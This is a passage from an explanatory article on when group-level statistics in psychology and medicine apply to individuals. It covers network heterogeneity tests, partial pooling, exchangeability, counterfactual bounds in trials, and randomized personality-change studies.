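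Jover Martínez, Waldorp and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Generalizability, and Heterogeneity of Dynamic Networks of Psychopathology*, applied it to university students. The students answered up to eight short surveys a day for 28 days, about 163 each on average, and the researchers built networks of ten variables, including worry, self-esteem, concentration and impulsivity. They then compared every pair among 173 students, and 3,793 of the 14,878 pairs, about a quarter, had different networks. (The paper prints 24.49%, but the counts give 25.49%.) A single shared network was the better model for the rest.

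If 15% of the students shared one network and the other 85% shared another, about a quarter of all pairs would be mismatched, even though a group model based on the majority would suit 85% of the students. The test results alone are not enough to tell whether the students were divided this way.

The same study tried to measure more directly how many students the group's network suited. For each student, the researchers compared a network that could contain any links with one limited to the links that were significant in the group. The criterion for comparing them has a setting, γ, that controls how strongly it favors simpler models. With γ at 0.5, the limited network was better for 127 of 174 students (73%). On the same data, the number fell to 13 at γ = 0.25 and to none at γ = 0. Jover Martínez and colleagues attribute this to weak, more personal links, which a strict setting leaves out.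 Some of these links will be real and others due to chance, and 163 surveys are too few to tell them apart reliably in a network of this size. The 73% therefore depends on the choice of γ and can't be read simply as the share of people to whom group results apply.

Ebrahimi, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Towards precision in the diagnostic profiling of patients*, used the test on 73 Dutch outpatients with major depression. Clinical guidelines base treatment for depression largely on overall severity, so they sorted the patients into 23 groups of two to six people with exactly the same severity score. Each patient had completed about 115 surveys on six symptoms over four weeks. They then tested whether one network could represent each group. It could not in groups that together contained 46 of the 73 patients (63.0%).

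To check for false alarms, Ebrahimi and colleagues simulated patients who all had the same network, with the same group sizes and missing answers as in the real data. The procedure placed only 2.2% of these patients in groups with differences, so ordinary sampling error explains very little of the 63%. But the simulated patients followed the model's assumptions, with stable relations between symptoms and answers distributed as the model expects. Real patients may not. If a patient's symptoms interact differently in the fourth week than in the first, that change could also make a group look mixed.

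The figure counts every member of a group in which the networks were not all equal, so one unusual patient in a group of six adds six people to the total. It is also imprecise because there are only 23 groups, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 41.0% to 82.1%. *Communicating causal effect heterogeneity* similarly argues that summaries of how people vary, such as the share of participants who show an effect, give an incomplete picture when they rest on single best guesses.

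The 63% among patients and the quarter among students do not show that depressed people differ more from one another. The students' figure is for pairs, while the patients' is for whole groups, which have more chances to contain a mismatch. In the example of students divided 85 to 15, a quarter of pairs would differ, but 38% of randomly chosen groups of three would contain a mismatch. The two studies also used different numbers of variables, which changes how easily the test detects a difference.

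Even when the test correctly detects that patients differ, it does not show how they differ. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of three women in their early twenties who had the same severity score. In one, lethargy preceded a loss of pleasure by about three hours. In another, a loss of pleasure preceded lethargy, and in the third, it followed irritability. A clinician might well want to treat these women differently. But each of these links is estimated from one person's surveys, and simulations by Hoekstra and colleagues show how often such links appear and disappear by chance. There is much stronger evidence that patients with the same severity score differ than there is for any particular difference between two of them.

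### Why finding no difference proves little

The test found no difference in three quarters of the student pairs, but defenders of group data can't conclude from this that those pairs were alike. The test also finds no difference when two people do differ but there are too few data to show it. Its power, or how often it detects a difference that exists, is probably low for networks of this size.

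The AIC penalty is one reason. With ten variables, giving two students separate networks adds 145 numbers, which carries a penalty of 290 points. If the students were identical, chance alone would improve the fit by about 145 points, and by more than 175 only about one time in twenty. The test is therefore very conservative, because true differences must improve the fit by roughly another 145 points before the test detects a difference. With 163 surveys each, two students could differ by 0.4 in ten of the 145 links, a large gap for a psychological relation, and the test could easily miss it. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose this conservative test partly to avoid overstating the differences between patients. Its conservatism makes a positive result more convincing, but it also weakens the evidence from a negative result.

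The estimate of how many pairs really differ also depends on the test's power. Suppose the test wrongly reports a difference for 2.2% of identical pairs, as in the simulation of patients. If it detects 80% of true differences, then about 30% of the student pairs must differ for it to report a difference in a quarter of them. If it detects half, 49% of the pairs must differ, including about a third of those in which it found no difference. If it detects only 30%, 84% must differ. The reported quarter is compatible with all three scenarios, and Jover Martínez and colleagues do not estimate the power. They advise caution because networks of eight to ten variables may need far more than 200 observations per person.

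Low power therefore causes opposite errors depending on the method. Comparing estimates by eye makes noise look like real differences between people, while a cautious test makes people look similar when there is too little data to tell them apart. The tests of conditional equivalence described earlier have the second problem.

To show that people are alike, a researcher has to estimate how much they differ and find that the difference is small. Bayesian methods can weigh evidence for similarity as well as for difference, and Hoekstra and colleagues suggest extending them to data collected over time. Every method still needs long series, though. Testing whether a person's correlation between two states is within 0.1 of a group value of 0.3 requires a standard error of about 0.05. By the formula, that takes about 330 occasions, or 11 months of daily questionnaires for one correlation in one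 person.

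## Using the group as a starting estimate for one person

Few patients will fill in a daily questionnaire for 11 months, so a clinician usually has a short, noisy record of one person and much more data on other people. Partial pooling combines the two by moving the person's own estimate part of the way towards the group average, which is why statisticians also call it shrinkage. The method requires an estimate of how much people differ, so it does not assume that they are alike. The more they differ, the less it relies on the group.

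### How partial pooling works

Suppose a woman rates her depressed mood and her loss of pleasure once a day for 52 days, and the two ratings correlate at 0.10. By the standard-error formula, the sampling error of that figure has a standard deviation of 0.14. In the first of Fisher and colleagues' samples, the same correlation averaged 0.47, and people's true correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.20 after subtracting chance. Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2023), in *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects*, give the usual rule for combining such figures:

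weight = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of sampling error)

estimate = weight × the person's own value + (1 − weight) × the group's average

The woman's data get a weight of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0196), or 0.67, so her estimate is 0.67 × 0.10 + 0.33 × 0.47, or 0.22.

The rule raises her figure because low estimates are more often too low than too high. Her estimate of 0.10 is equally far from true correlations of 0.24 and −0.04, so chance would produce it about equally often from either. But if true correlations are normally distributed, people at 0.24 are about 13 times as common as people at −0.04. Based on her data alone, the chance that her true correlation is negative is about 24%, and including the group's data lowers it to about 3%.

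The estimate depends heavily on how long she keeps answering. The table assumes that her own correlation stays at 0.10.

| Days of ratings | Standard deviation of sampling error | Weight on her own data | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 52 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.14 |

In a population like this one, with 52 days of data per person, pooled estimates would typically be wrong by 0.11, compared with 0.14 for estimates from each person's data alone and 0.20 for the group average applied to everyone.

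Researchers often compare partial pooling with its two extremes, a separate model for each person and a single model for everyone. The 2025 study *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* shows why neither extreme works well. It modeled 4,871 outbreaks of aggression among young autistic psychiatric inpatients, 1,287 of them by one person. A single model would mostly describe that person, while separate models would fit chance patterns in patients with few outbreaks. *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation*, an experiment on cooperation games, reports that a partially pooled model predicted more accurately than either extreme.

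Pooled estimates understate how much people differ, which matters to anyone comparing people. In the example, the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.20, but the pooled estimates have one of 0.16. Estimates made separately for each person exaggerate the differences, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

### Who loses from pooling

Pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but less accurate for some people. With 52 days of data, about one person in nine can expect a more accurate estimate from their own data alone. These are people whose true correlation is below about 0.15 or above about 0.79. Someone with a true correlation of −0.10 would get a pooled estimate of about +0.09 on average, which has the wrong sign. With only ten days of data, the estimate would average +0.33, because the group average gets three quarters of the weight.

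The best-known example predicts baseball players' batting averages, meaning the share of their turns at bat that produce a hit. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) made these predictions for 18 players from only each player's first 45 turns of the 1970 season. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) reprints the data. Using each player's own early average as the prediction gives a typical error of about 0.065. Predicting the group's average of 0.265 for every player gives 0.037. Partial pooling, with a weight of only about 0.21 on the player's own record, gives about 0.034.

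Roberto Clemente, the best batter on the list, started at 0.400 and hit 0.346 for the rest of the season. Partial pooling predicted 0.290, which was 0.056 too low. His early average was too high by about as much, so pooling did not improve his estimate. Pericchi and Perez trace the problem to the assumption that true abilities follow a normal distribution, which makes exceptional people extremely rare and moves every player's estimate towards the average by the same proportion. They instead use distributions with heavier tails, which still move ordinary players' estimates towards the average but give the group much less influence on the estimate for someone far from it.

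This protection can make some estimates worse, because an extreme record can also come from bad luck. Thurman Munson hit 0.178 in his first 45 turns at bat and 0.316 afterwards. A rule that gives extreme records more weight will sometimes give too much weight to one like his.

Giacomini and colleagues criticize the usual method for a "tyranny of the majority" because it is designed to minimize total error, but many decisions, such as whether to dismiss a teacher, concern one person. Their alternative bases each person's weight on that person's own history. In one version, the weight depends on how well the person's own record and the common average have predicted that person so far. This needs fewer assumptions about the rest of the group, but a short history gives only a rough idea of which predictor is better.

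The mathematics behind the average gain comes from the statistician Charles Stein, who proved in 1956 that when someone estimates three or more quantities at once, separate estimates do not give the lowest expected total error. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson explain in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that the quantities need not be related. Shrinking the 18 batting averages and the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago towards a common average also reduces the expected total error. So the theorem cannot justify the choice of a group, and it does not guarantee a better estimate of any single quantity. To claim that pooling improves the estimate for this woman in particular, a researcher needs a reason to treat her as a typical draw from the group.

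Partial pooling also assumes that the same model structure fits everyone. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) describes it as a way to combine single-person studies by using one model structure for all of them and letting some parameter values vary. This assumption is harmless when estimating a single correlation, but if one person's answers reflect three factors and another's reflect five, there is no common set of loadings to pool.

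### Whether a frequency applies to one person

A clinician who says that the woman's correlation is probably around 0.22 is using facts about other people as evidence about her. James Lamiell holds that this is a mistake. His example, from a 2019 book, is a doctor who knows that about 85% of patients improve on penicillin. The doctor may be well advised to prescribe it, but cannot claim to know that this particular patient has an 85% chance of improving, because the percentage describes a series of patients as a whole. In *Further Critical Reflections on the Notion of a "Population Psychology"* (Lamiell, 2024), he adds that studies of populations yield "knowledge of no one", and that stating the results as probabilities does not change this.

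Lars-Gunnar Lundh, a psychologist, shares much of Lamiell's criticism of the field. In a *Book review* (2025), he agrees that nobody can know from group results whether a given patient will benefit, but he rejects the idea that such results have no bearing on the patient. He cites two philosophical positions. One is David Lewis's Principal Principle, which Lundh takes to mean that our confidence in a single case should follow the general probability of all such cases. The other is a 2010 argument by James that population data can guide a decision about an individual without being true of that individual. Both positions support following treatment guidelines. Lamiell had written that clinicians are right to resist treatment prescriptions based on group results, and Lundh replies that this would seem to permit anything, including exorcism.

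Lamiell replied in *Commentary on Lundh's (2025) Review of Psychology's Misuse of Statistics* (2025) that Lundh had misread him. He opposes prescriptions because they also forbid the alternatives, so an insurer or a government agency decides which treatments a patient may have, using evidence that may not apply to that patient. He does not object to recommendations guided but not regulated by trial results.

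Lundh and Lamiell also disagree about percentages. Lundh cites an analysis of 409 trials in which 42% of depressed patients responded to cognitive-behavior therapy, compared with 19% in control groups, and calls this a report about individuals. Lamiell replies that a percentage gives the size of a subset, and a subset of patients is a population. He is right about that, since the 42% figure does not identify which patients responded.

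Lamiell's distinction between recommending and prescribing answers the exorcism objection, but it also concedes most of what is in dispute. A trial result can guide a recommendation only if it is a reason to expect one outcome more than another in the patient being advised. If the 85% had no bearing on the next patient, the doctor would have no more reason to suggest penicillin than a sugar pill. Lamiell's remaining position is close to the view Lundh attributes to James, that the frequency is a good reason to act even though it is not a fact about the patient.

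The Principal Principle does not settle the matter in Lundh's favor either. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, states it more narrowly. If you learn that the objective chance of an event is 0.6, and nothing else, you should be 60% confident that it will happen. The principle applies only once you know the chance, and it gives no way of finding it. It therefore can't show whether Lamiell is right to deny that the 85% is this patient's chance.

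### Exchangeability

Dawid's own account gives a better answer, which depends on what people mean by probability. Someone who defines it as the frequency of an outcome in a long series can apply that frequency to one case only if the cases are identical in all relevant characteristics, and patients are not. But someone who treats probability as a measure of their own uncertainty, expressed by the odds at which they would bet, needs only exchangeability. This means they know nothing that sets one case apart from the others, so the order of the cases doesn't affect their expectations.

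The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that anyone who regards a series of cases as exchangeable must believe that the frequency of the outcome will settle at some value as the series grows. He also proved that if they learned that value, and nothing else, they should use it as their probability for each single case.

Exchangeability is a much weaker condition than similarity. Dawid gives the example of a teacher who has never met the students about to take an examination. The teacher knows that some are brilliant and some are not, but not which, so the overall failure rate is the right probability for any one of them. If the teacher then learns that one student, Karl, is particularly bright, the failure rate is still correct for the group but no longer right for Karl.

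The same reasoning applies to penicillin. Suppose, to simplify, that the drug works on every patient whose bacteria are susceptible and on nobody else, and that 85% of patients have susceptible bacteria. The drug will then either work on a given patient or not, so the 85% is not a property of the patient, as Lamiell says. But a doctor without a laboratory test should still be 85% confident that each new patient will improve, and over 1,000 patients about 850 would. Once the test comes back, the doctor's confidence should change to 100% or 0%.

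Dawid also explains how to check such figures without knowing any individual's "true" risk. Forecasts are calibrated if, among all the cases given a probability of 30%, the event happens about 30% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every evening is calibrated but does not distinguish wet days from dry ones. Dawid therefore asks for calibration within every subset that the forecaster could have picked out from the available information. The doctor who says 85% to everyone passes this stricter test before the laboratory results arrive, but fails it by still saying 85% to everyone afterwards.

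### Choosing the reference group

Most mistakes in practice come from the choice of group, because a person belongs to many groups. Fisher and colleagues' first sample mixed 43 patients with 35 healthy volunteers. Suppose the correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure averages 0.60 among the patients and 0.30 among the volunteers, which is consistent with the overall average of 0.47. If the total spread is the same as before, the standard deviation within each subgroup is smaller, about 0.13. The woman whose own correlation is 0.10 then has an estimate of about 0.36 if she is a patient and 0.20 if she is a volunteer, even though her data are the same.

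*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) notes that a model with information about subgroups pulls each estimate towards the value it predicts for that kind of case, rather than towards one common average. But someone still has to choose which information to include.

Dawid shows that two sensible ways to estimate one person's risk can conflict. If Karl fails 10% of his other examinations and 40% of other students fail statistics, one could put his risk of failing statistics at either 10% or 40%. Neither estimate accounts for both Karl's ability and the difficulty of the examination, as a proper one must. Dawid says that a method for combining them exists in principle, but that it relies on advanced mathematics and is hard to put into practice.

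Narrowing the group does not solve the problem. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. Matching him with people of the same age, sex and smoking habits gives a more relevant frequency. But each added characteristic leaves fewer people, until only Sam is left, and there is little evidence that the frequency would stabilize along the way. The choice of group matters a lot in medicine, because *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reports that valid prediction methods can give the same person very different risks.

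Dawid reaches a pragmatic conclusion: if asked for the risk that a prisoner will commit a violent act after release, he would consider everything he knew about this man and about others, and state the odds at which he would bet. Other people would have reason to trust the figure if his earlier forecasts had matched what happened. He also sees a case for deliberately using only a few simple characteristics, which would make the forecasts less specific to the person but much easier to check.

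For personality data, this suggests pooling towards a group chosen in advance by a few known characteristics, such as age and diagnosis, and testing the predictions on people outside the sample. A psychologist who picks the group after seeing the patient's scores can get almost any estimate.

### How much a typical correlation reveals

Even with a well-chosen group, the evidence about one person is often weak. *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) measures how weak it is in the ordinary case where a psychologist knows someone's score on one characteristic and wants to guess another. It divides the population into low, medium and high thirds on each characteristic, so a random guess would be right 33.3% of the time. The table shows how often people fall in the same third on both, assuming normal distributions.

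| What goes together | Correlation | Everyone | Low or high scorers | Medium scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and physical health | 0.05 | 34.7% | 35.3% | 33.4% |
| A parent's trait and a child's | 0.15 | 37.5% | 39.4% | 33.7% |
| Conscientiousness and job performance | 0.25 | 40.5% | 43.6% | 34.3% |
| Self-rating and rating by someone close | 0.50 | 49.2% | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| The same trait a few years apart | 0.80 | 64.9% | 72.1% | 50.4% |

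Most correlations in psychology lie between 0.15 and 0.25. At that strength, about 40% of people in the lowest or highest third on one characteristic are in the same third on the other. A medium score on one is almost useless for predicting the other, partly because the person could be either low or high on it. Mõttus concludes that statements such as "a person high in x is likely to be high in y" are usually wrong, because they hold for half of the people high in x only when the correlation is above 0.40.

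The figures improve only slowly as scores become more extreme. Someone two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, roughly the top 2%, has only about a 53% chance of being in the top third for job performance.

Richard Kennaway set a much higher bar in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction* (1998). He asked how often one could correctly predict merely whether a person is above or below average on one variable from the other. For normally distributed variables the share of correct predictions is

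share correct = arccos(−r) / π

where r is the correlation. This gives 67% for a correlation of 0.5 and 80% for 0.8. To be right 95% of the time, one needs a correlation of about 0.99, which hardly ever occurs in psychology. One could make predictions only about people with extreme scores, but at a correlation of 0.5, fewer than 5 people in 1,000 score far enough from the average for a 95% reliable prediction.

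The arithmetic is correct, so a trait score can't be treated as a diagnosis. But 95% is a convention borrowed from significance testing, and many reasonable decisions rest on much less. An employer who hires 100 people from the top third in conscientiousness can expect about 44 high performers instead of 33, and about 24 low performers instead of 33. The employer gains from this, but the score is a poor basis for judging any one applicant, because 56% of the people who would have performed best are outside the top third in conscientiousness and never get the job. Kennaway compares such an employer to a casino, which doesn't care about the outcome of any particular bet.

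### Standing, fluctuation and change

Kennaway also argued that group statistics are irrelevant to the relationship between two variables in one person, because the task is impossible without enough data on that person, and anyone who has enough doesn't need the group. Partial pooling is a counterexample to the claim of impossibility. In the example with 52 days of ratings, using the group's data cut the average squared error by a third.

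But the group data in that example were other people's within-person correlations. Kennaway was objecting to the use of the single correlation that a survey produces, and there his objection largely holds. Among the invented typists, errors and speed correlate at +0.6 within every person but at −0.52 in the survey. Suppose one typist's own correlation after 20 occasions is exactly 0.6. A researcher who used the survey's correlation as the starting estimate, with the same spread of 0.20 as before, would end up with an estimate of about 0.2, even though her own data alone had given the correct one.

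A one-time survey can supply a starting estimate of a person's standing on a trait, but a starting estimate of how one person's states move together has to come from studies that followed many people over time. Mõttus's percentages also apply to these within-person correlations, with occasions in place of people. In one study of social interactions, how expressive people felt correlated at 0.60 with how satisfied they were, so for the average participant, knowing how expressive they felt in an interaction would let us place it in the right third for satisfaction 53% of the time.

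Neither kind of data lets us predict what would happen if someone's personality changed. Mõttus imagines a program that raises conscientiousness from low to medium in 100,000 people and so lifts nearly 2,000 of them out of the lowest third for health, but he makes clear that this assumes the link is directly causal. Pooling more people makes the estimate of the correlation more precise, but doesn't turn it into an estimate of a causal effect.

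## What randomized experiments show about individuals

Randomized experiments can provide the causal estimates that correlations can't, because the researcher makes the change being studied. Chance decides which participants receive an intervention, and the researcher compares their average outcome with that of the other participants. This comparison estimates the average effect, which is the mean of what the intervention does to each member of a population. It does not require homogeneity, so the estimate of the mean is correct even if the intervention helps some people and harms others.

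### One outcome out of two

A person's effect is the difference between two outcomes, the one that would follow with the intervention, Y(1), and the one that would follow without it, Y(0). A person, unlike a computer program, can't be copied, so we see only one of the two and can't calculate the difference. The average effect avoids this problem because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

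average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

Suppose four depressed patients would score 10, 14, 18 and 22 on a symptom scale in three months without therapy, and 4, 14, 8 and 24 with it. Therapy would lower the first three scores by 6, 0 and 10 points and raise the fourth by 2, so the average would fall by 3.5, from 16 to 12.5. In a large population with equal numbers of these four kinds of patient, a random half would contain nearly equal numbers of each. If that half had therapy and the other half didn't, their average scores would be close to 12.5 and 16. The difference would therefore be close to the average effect, even though the researcher never sees both scores for any patient and no patient has an effect of 3.5. If patients chose whether to have therapy, those with milder symptoms might choose it more often, and the averages would differ for that reason too.

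Random assignment balances the people in the two groups, but it doesn't ensure that an effect found at one time will hold at another. Adolf and Fried recommend randomization as a way to apply group results to the average person, but only if effects are stable over time. For example, a trial in 2020 estimates what therapy did for its patients that year. Applying the result to a patient today assumes that therapy still works as well, and applying it to a second course assumes that therapy works as well the second time.

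### What the average leaves open

In the 409 trials that Lundh cites, 42% of depressed patients responded to cognitive-behavior therapy, compared with 19% in control groups. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute and relative outcomes of psychotherapies for eight mental disorders*, also found that 42% of patients with major depression responded, meaning that their symptoms fell by at least half. *Does the use of pharmacotherapy interact with the effects of psychotherapy?* reports 43% with treatment and 22% in control groups.

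Someone might conclude from 42% and 19% that therapy made the difference for 23% of patients and no difference to the rest. The trials do not establish this. Patients fall into four types, according to what would happen to them with and without therapy. Let a be the share who would respond either way, b the share who would respond only with therapy, h the share who would respond only without it, and n the share who would not respond in either case. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of types, so

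a + b = 42%

a + h = 19%

a + b + h + n = 100%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b − h = 23%. Since h can't be negative, b is at least 23%. From the first line, b is also at most 42%, and from the second, h is between 0% and 19%. Both ends of each range are possible, because a can be anything from 0% to 19% without making any other share negative.

| What would happen to the patient | Nobody loses a response | Unrelated outcomes | As many as possible lose one |
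|---|---|---|---|
| Responds either way | 19% | 8% | 0% |
| Responds only with therapy | 23% | 34% | 42% |
| Responds only without therapy | 0% | 11% | 19% |
| Responds in neither case | 58% | 47% | 39% |

All three populations would produce the same trial results. In the middle column, a patient's chance of responding with therapy is unrelated to their chance of responding without it. That is unlikely, because some depressions lift more easily than others, so the truth is probably closer to the left-hand column. But this is a judgment about depression that the trials can't confirm.

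Doctors often summarize a trial by the number needed to treat, meaning how many patients must receive a treatment for one more of them to respond. With response rates of 42% and 19%, it is 1 / 0.23, or about 4.3. The Mental Elf, a website on mental health research, gives 4.8 for major depression, based on the analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues. These figures match the share of patients who benefit in the left-hand column, one in four or five, but not in the right-hand column, where two in five benefit and nearly one in five would have done better without therapy. The difference for those patients may be very small, since a patient whose symptoms would fall by 52% without therapy and 48% with it counts as losing a response.

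Information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose that 60% of severely depressed patients respond with therapy and 10% without it, while 24% of mildly depressed patients respond with therapy and 28% without it. If half the patients are severely depressed, the overall rates are still 42% and 19%. But at least 50% of the severe group must respond only with therapy, and at least 4% of the mild group must respond only without it. Overall, then, at least 25% of patients respond only with therapy and at least 2% respond only without it.

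Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove that in such cases a trial's data can show that a treatment harms some individuals only when they also show that it does harm on average. The data determine the share of people harmed only if everybody or nobody in one of the groups has the outcome, a situation that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs."

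Sarvet and Stensrud apply the result to an invented example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, in which a drug lowers the death rate among men by 28 percentage points in a trial. Records of men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug make it possible to work out that it would still kill 21% of men. Mueller and Pearl conclude that doctors have to reason about what would have happened to a patient under the choice that wasn't made. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the same records can be used to identify who is at risk, because the drug raises the death rate by 70 points among men who would not have chosen it. A doctor can act on that without knowing what would have happened to any one man.

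The mix of types may not matter to a doctor who knows nothing that distinguishes a depressed patient from the others, because therapy raises the chance of a response from 19% to 42% in every column of the table. But it does matter to a doctor who thinks preventing a recovery is worse than failing to cause one.

### Claims that describe a minority

In many psychological experiments, each participant goes through every condition, so researchers can count how many people show the average pattern. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, did this for ten publications on moral and social judgment, including one of their own. In that study, participants on average rated someone who helped a stranger as morally better than someone who helped a cousin, but the ratings reversed when the helper had to choose between the two. The published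 claim was that "people judged" in this way, although only 62 of 203 people did in one experiment.

| Published claim, shortened | Participants who showed the whole pattern |
|---|---|
| Helping a distant person is less acceptable the closer the person who goes without help | 3 of 97, and 30 of 397 in another experiment |
| A beard makes people recognize anger, but not happiness, faster and more accurately | 29 of 219 |
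| Helping a stranger is better than helping a relative, except when choosing between them | 62 of 203, and 59 of 203 in another experiment |
| Reacting to an accusation with anger or silence looks guiltier than staying calm | 52 of 136 |
| People think Black targets have harder lives than white ones, especially if male | 66 of 131 |

But when McManus and colleagues surveyed 588 laypeople and 244 researchers, 73% to 88% of each group, depending on the example, took such a claim to describe most of a study's participants. McManus and colleagues deliberately looked for cases of the problem, so their counts do not show how common it is. They also note that the claim in the top row went beyond what the group averages supported, so it is a poor example of averages misleading people.

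The counts are low partly because they include only participants who showed every part of a pattern. In the study of strangers and cousins, 51% of participants showed the first difference and 55% showed the reversal. If the two were unrelated, about 28% would show both, close to the 30% who did. Ranking four people at random would produce the order in the top row about 4% of the time.

McManus and colleagues also created datasets in which every effect was statistically significant but none of the 100 participants showed all of them. This can happen, for example, if half the participants show a two-point difference on only the first of two judgments and the other half show it on only the second. Both differences then average one point, but nobody shows both.

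Experiments that put different people in each condition don't allow such counts, and their averages can differ even more from what any individual thinks. McManus and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which Michael Birnbaum asked some people to rate how large the number 9 is and others to rate 221. The average rating was higher for 9, probably because people compared it with small numbers and compared 221 with other three-digit ones. The randomized comparison correctly estimated how the number shown affects the rating, but it would be absurd to conclude that people think 9 is larger than 221.

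### Lasting differences or passing fluctuation

Stephen Senn has long argued that when some patients improve on a drug and others don't, medical researchers tend to conclude too readily that the drug suits only some patients. But a patient's condition also varies from month to month, whatever the treatment. A response rate of 42% could mean that 42% of patients would respond every time, or that every patient has a 42% chance of responding each time. A trial that treats each patient once gives the same result in both cases.

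The same doubt applies to the counts by McManus and colleagues. Suppose every participant has a true difference of half a point in the expected direction on each of two judgments, but single measurements of these differences vary independently around that value with a standard deviation of one point. About 69% of participants would then show the expected direction on one judgment, and only 48% would show it on both, even though the pattern is true of everyone.

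To address this objection, McManus and colleagues ran four further experiments to reduce noise in people's ratings. Giving participants practice with the rating scale raised the share who showed the whole pattern from 24% to 27%, which could be chance. Letting them see all the scenarios before they judged any lowered it to 19%, and matching the scenarios more closely lowered it to 17%. So these sources of noise don't explain the low counts. But none of these three changes shows whether the same person would give the same answers next week. McManus and colleagues say researchers need many trials per condition from each participant to estimate how common an effect is in a population.

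A repeated crossover trial can test whether a treatment suits only some people. In an ordinary crossover trial, each patient receives both the treatment and the control, in random order. Suppose 100 people with migraine take a drug for one month and a placebo for another, and 60 do better on the drug. The researchers then repeat both months. If the drug suits only some people, the same 60 will do better on it again. If everyone has a 60% chance of doing better on the drug, about 36 of those 60 will do so again, along with about 24 of the other 40. The first round alone can't distinguish the two cases, because it contains only one comparison per person.

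With a pain scale, the calculation resembles the earlier one for sampling error:

difference between drug and placebo in one round = person's lasting effect + fluctuation in that round

Fluctuation in one round is unrelated to fluctuation in the other, so the covariance between people's drug-placebo differences in the two rounds equals the variance of the drug's lasting effects. Suppose the drug lowers pain by two points on average, the differences have a variance of 4 in each round, and the covariance between rounds is 1. If everything is normally distributed, about 16% of people do worse on the drug than on the placebo in any one round. But the lasting effects have a standard deviation of 1, so the drug is worse than the placebo in the long run for only about 2%.

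The design works for a limited set of treatments. It works for migraine because the drug wears off and the headaches come back. Psychotherapy is supposed to have lasting effects, and a patient who has recovered can't start the next round in the same condition. So the design can't narrow the 23% to 42% range for depression.

If therapy helps some people much more than others, a trial that treats each patient once will usually find more widely spread scores in the treated group than in the control group. But equal spreads are only weak evidence that everyone benefits equally. If both groups' scores have a standard deviation of 10, the effects could be identical for everyone. The effects could also have a standard deviation of 5, provided that therapy tends to lower high scores more than low ones.

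### Trying to change personality at random

Researchers can't randomly assign people to be conscientious. Nearly all correlations between traits, and between traits and outcomes such as health, come from comparing people who also differ in upbringing, income and much else. The defense that randomization lets us interpret group averages causally therefore doesn't apply to these correlations. We would learn something about health from Mõttus's program for raising conscientiousness in 100,000 people only if someone ran it as an experiment.

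Researchers can, however, randomly assign people to a program that aims to change one trait, then check whether other traits change too. This shows the effect of that program, not of the trait in general. For example, making typists hurry and giving them 100 days of practice would both raise typing speed, but hurrying would increase errors and practice would reduce them. The effects on other traits may also be small. If conscientiousness and agreeableness correlate at 0.3 entirely because conscientiousness makes people more agreeable, a program that raises conscientiousness by half a standard deviation should raise agreeableness by 0.15 standard deviations. A trial needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

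*Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the largest trials. Its 1,523 participants chose a trait to change and then used a smartphone app called PEACH for three months. A chatbot in the app set them tasks and gave feedback. According to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, about a quarter wanted to become less prone to negative emotions, a quarter more conscientious and a quarter more extraverted. People who used the app reported larger changes in their chosen trait than people randomly assigned to wait. Friends and relatives noticed smaller changes, and only in people who wanted more of a trait.

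Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, looked at the parts of each trait separately. People who wanted to become more extraverted reported a rise of 0.89 standard deviations in sociability, but their assertiveness and energy, which belong to the same trait, barely changed. Those who wanted to become more conscientious reported being more productive and organized but no more responsible. Researchers group such qualities into one trait because answers about them correlate across people, but the qualities did not all change together when participants tried to change. This could be because participants worked only on the parts they cared about.

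Participants also changed in some parts of traits they had not chosen to work on. For example, they became more comfortable with themselves whatever their goal. But Olaru and colleagues compared people with others who had chosen different goals, not with the randomly assigned waiting group, so the app may not have caused these changes. Only 36% of the original participants completed the questionnaire after three months.

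A more recent experiment with 3,434 adults, *Can personality be deliberately changed?*, provides better evidence because it included a placebo. Participants either trained a character strength of their choice online for eight weeks, did a placebo activity, or waited. Compared with those who waited, people who trained became more extraverted and agreeable and less neurotic, although they had not trained those traits directly. But the placebo group changed by similar amounts, so the changes probably came from something the two activities shared, such as having a regular task or expecting to improve. Participants' acquaintances saw no difference between the groups.

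Smaller trials can't settle whether untargeted traits change. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* found that coaching made people more conscientious but had no effect on neuroticism, and described the effect as specific to the trait. Only 44 people remained at the end, some with multiple sclerosis and the others healthy older adults. With 22 people per group, a trial would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, far larger than any likely effect on an untargeted trait.

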